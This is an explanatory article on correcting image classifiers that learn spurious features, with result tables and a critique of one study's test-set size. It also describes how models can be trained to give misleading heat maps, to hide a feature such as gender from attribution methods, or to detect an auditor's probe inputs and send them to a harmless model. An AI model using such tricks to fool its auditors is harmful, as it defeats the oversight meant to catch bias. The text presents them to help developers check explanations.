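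None of the six methods improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where the known fault was again the coloured patches. The researchers had removed the pictures with patches from the test set, and the uncorrected network still scored 88.4%. After correcting the network for the patches, they noticed another possible bad feature in the heat maps, the dark corners of some photographs.

### Results by group

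Later comparisons report accuracy by group more often. Heo and colleagues' 2023 work on perturbing the marked features gives separate group accuracies for a similar collection of skin lesions, in which only benign lesions had patches. The method in the last row combines the gradient penalty with the most harmful perturbations.

| Correction | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Cancer (%) | Worst group (%) |
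|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 |

The last column can be lower than every group's average because the researchers averaged the worst group's score from each run, and the worst group was not always the same.

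All three corrections raised worst-group accuracy but made the network miss more cancers. With the gradient penalty alone, it recognised 63.2% of the cancers instead of 79.6%. A doctor would probably reject that trade-off, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. Khani and Liang found similar trade-offs between groups after deleting features, so developers should publish the accuracy for every group, not only the lowest.

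*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares explanation-based corrections with methods that need no explanations. One method that needs none, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced groups. It improved average group accuracy moderately. The explanation-based methods usually improved it much more, and they ranked first on every data set except one version of a collection of tissue images. The counterexample method Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation had the best average result. Some of the other methods were more competitive on worst-group accuracy, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

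### Why a better explanation is weak evidence

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how often explanations highlighted the grey square. Their "wrong reason" score is

WR = (marked pixels that the explanation highlights) / (all marked pixels),

where a pixel counts as highlighted if its attribution exceeds a threshold, such as the average over the test set. If the square has 16 pixels and the explanation highlights four of them, the score is 25%. The table gives the scores for the digits, in per cent, with three ways of explaining each network.

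| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty did best on the kind of explanation it trained directly. A developer who checked the input-gradient penalty only with input gradients would conclude that the network ignored the square completely. The improvement appears real but smaller when measured with the other two kinds of explanation. On the skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the score from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME, while test accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

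Explanations can also change when the model's reasons hardly do. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately trained image networks to give misleading heat maps. They minimised

L = cross-entropy + λ · (average squared difference between the heat map and a chosen mask),

with a mask that covered, for instance, only the edge of the picture. Friedrich and colleagues' version of HINT has a loss of the same form, with a mask that covers the right evidence. Either loss rewards a certain heat map, whether or not the network relies on the highlighted region.

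The manipulated networks lost about two percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one network, the manipulation moved the Grad-CAM heat map to the edge in 89% of the photographs. In another test, the researchers made a network's explanation for "elephant" highlight a fire engine in the same picture.

Researchers tested which regions a manipulated network used by altering pixels in order of importance and measuring how the prediction changed. Altering the regions highlighted in the original heat map affected the original and manipulated networks almost equally. Altering the newly highlighted regions had less effect than altering random ones. The manipulated network still relied on the old regions, so its new heat map was misleading.

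Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, hid a single feature, such as gender, with a penalty very close to the one that Ross and colleagues use for correction. It adds to the loss L the average size of its gradient with respect to that feature:

L′ = L + (α/n) · Σ |∂L/∂x_ij|,

where the sum runs over the *n* training examples *i*, and *j* is the feature to hide. On census data, LIME had placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people, and after this training it did so for about 29. Five other explanation methods changed in the same way, although the penalty acted only on gradients.

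The networks still used the hidden features. Dimanov and colleagues trained comparison networks with the feature held constant, and these were less accurate than the manipulated ones. The manipulation lowered accuracy on the test data by two to six percentage points and changed between 7% and 19% of the predictions.

### How predictions can stay the same

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such manipulation is possible. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are input features. Training determines the model's behaviour along those directions, but many explanations also depend on its behaviour in the others.

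Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by

score = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient exposes the discrimination, because gender has by far the larger weight. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. It can now add 1,000 · (0.4 · income − tax) to the score, which is zero for every real applicant. The new formula is

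score = 0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · tax.

Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the explanation now shows two large financial weights and a tiny one for gender.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version for several gradient-based explanations. If the data vary in *d* directions and the input has *D* features, then for any target explanation, some model makes the same predictions on the data as the original and has an explanation that differs from the target by at most *d*/*D*, measured as the average squared difference after rescaling. With ten directions and 1,000 features, the limit is 0.01. In their experiments, image networks produced heat maps shaped like the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

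Penalising a model's explanations during training can make them misleading by accident, as in the toy formula that gave "host" a gradient of zero without changing any prediction.

### Independent checks

A second explanation method helps catch accidental failures, as the scores for the grey square show, but it is less reliable against deliberate deception, since Dimanov and colleagues misled six methods at once. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the system in Slack and colleagues' *How can we fool LIME and SHAP?* detects an auditor's artificial inputs because they look unlike the training data. It sends those inputs to a harmless model while still using the biased one for real applicants.

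Changing an input directly gives better evidence, provided that the changed input could really occur. Changing an applicant from a woman to a man raises the score by 1.8 under both of the bank's formulas, which reveals the discrimination whatever the explanation shows. Changing income alone would be misleading, because nobody's income rises without their tax. Raising income by 1 and tax by 0.4 together changes the score by

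400.1 − 1,000 · 0.4 = 0.1,

the same as under the original formula.

Anders and colleagues build this principle into the explanation itself by keeping only the part of it that lies along directions in which the data vary. The corrected explanations were much harder to manipulate. However, the method requires estimating those directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a dataset of small photographs.

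Developers able to retrain the model can also train a version with the feature held constant and compare it with the corrected model. If the corrected model is clearly more accurate on data where the feature is informative, it probably still uses the feature. The comparison can't detect proxies for the feature, because both models may rely on them.

### A comparison on photographs of men and women

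Satriani and colleagues compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two on 1,830 photographs, each with one main person whom the first author had labelled as male or female. To simulate feedback, they used masks that outlined the people and treated everything outside the outlines as irrelevant. Each round of correction used five pictures that the network either was uncertain about or had classified confidently and correctly.

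The researchers measured how well the heat maps matched the outlines with the Dice score,

Dice = 2 · (pixels in both) / (highlighted pixels + pixels in the outline),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a heat map highlights 1,500 pixels, the person occupies 1,000, and 500 are in both, the score is 0.4. The table shows the uncorrected network and four of the 22 other settings.

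| Method | Pictures chosen | Copies of each | Accuracy (%) | Dice | Person highlighted (%) | Background highlighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 74.58 | 0.316 | 35 | 31 |
| CAIPI | uncertain | 1 | 75.42 | 0.343 | 34 | 22 |
| CAIPI | confident | 5 | 66.10 | 0.502 | 49 | 18 |
| Gradient penalty | confident | – | 72.35 | 0.356 | 39 | 19 |
| Combination | confident | 1 | 74.85 | 0.463 | 47 | 18 |

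CAIPI produced both the best accuracy and the best overlap, but with different settings. The combination seems to offer the best compromise, but its overlap is weaker evidence than CAIPI's because the researchers measured it with the same explanation method they had used in the penalty. CAIPI only changes the training pictures, so its heat maps improved without being trained directly.

The test set is too small to reliably show small differences in accuracy. The paper gives its size as 257 pictures, for which an accuracy of about 75% has a 95% margin of error of ±5.3 percentage points. The actual test set may have been smaller. The paper's training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712 pictures, 118 fewer than the full dataset. The accuracies of the uncorrected network and of all six CAIPI settings correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 118, but none do out of 257. With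 118 pictures, the margin of error is ±7.9 points.

On that reading, the most accurate CAIPI setting got 89 pictures right and the uncorrected network got 88. One extra picture, after a search through 22 settings, is no evidence of an improvement. The setting with the best overlap got 78 right, ten fewer than the uncorrected network. That loss would be statistically significant if there were at most 26 pictures that only one of the two networks got right. With 257 test pictures, the same percentages would mean a loss of about 22, and the limit would be about 126 such pictures. Developers should therefore count these disagreements as well as compare totals.

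Satriani and colleagues also report that the corrections made the errors fairer, but the balance improved because the network got worse for both sexes, and slightly more so for men. Women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% in the uncorrected network to 52.0% with the best-overlap setting. At the same time, wrongly classified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of all test pictures, and wrongly classified men from 11.7% to 16.3%.

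A fall in accuracy could still mean the correction worked if the backgrounds in the test pictures were clues to the person's sex. The researchers could easily check this by using the outlines to move each person to a background typical of the other sex, then measuring accuracy again. A run with randomly placed outlines would show whether the overlap came from the content of the masks.

Results with these masks can't show that the network stopped relying on stereotypes about clothing, because the masks include clothes and hair. CAIPI therefore leaves both unchanged in every copy, and the penalty doesn't apply to them. A network that identified women only by their skirts could still get a high Dice score. The researchers expected this bias to remain, although it was one of the stereotypes they hoped to address. Measuring it would require separate masks for clothing, or a test group of people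 whose clothes are unusual for their sex.
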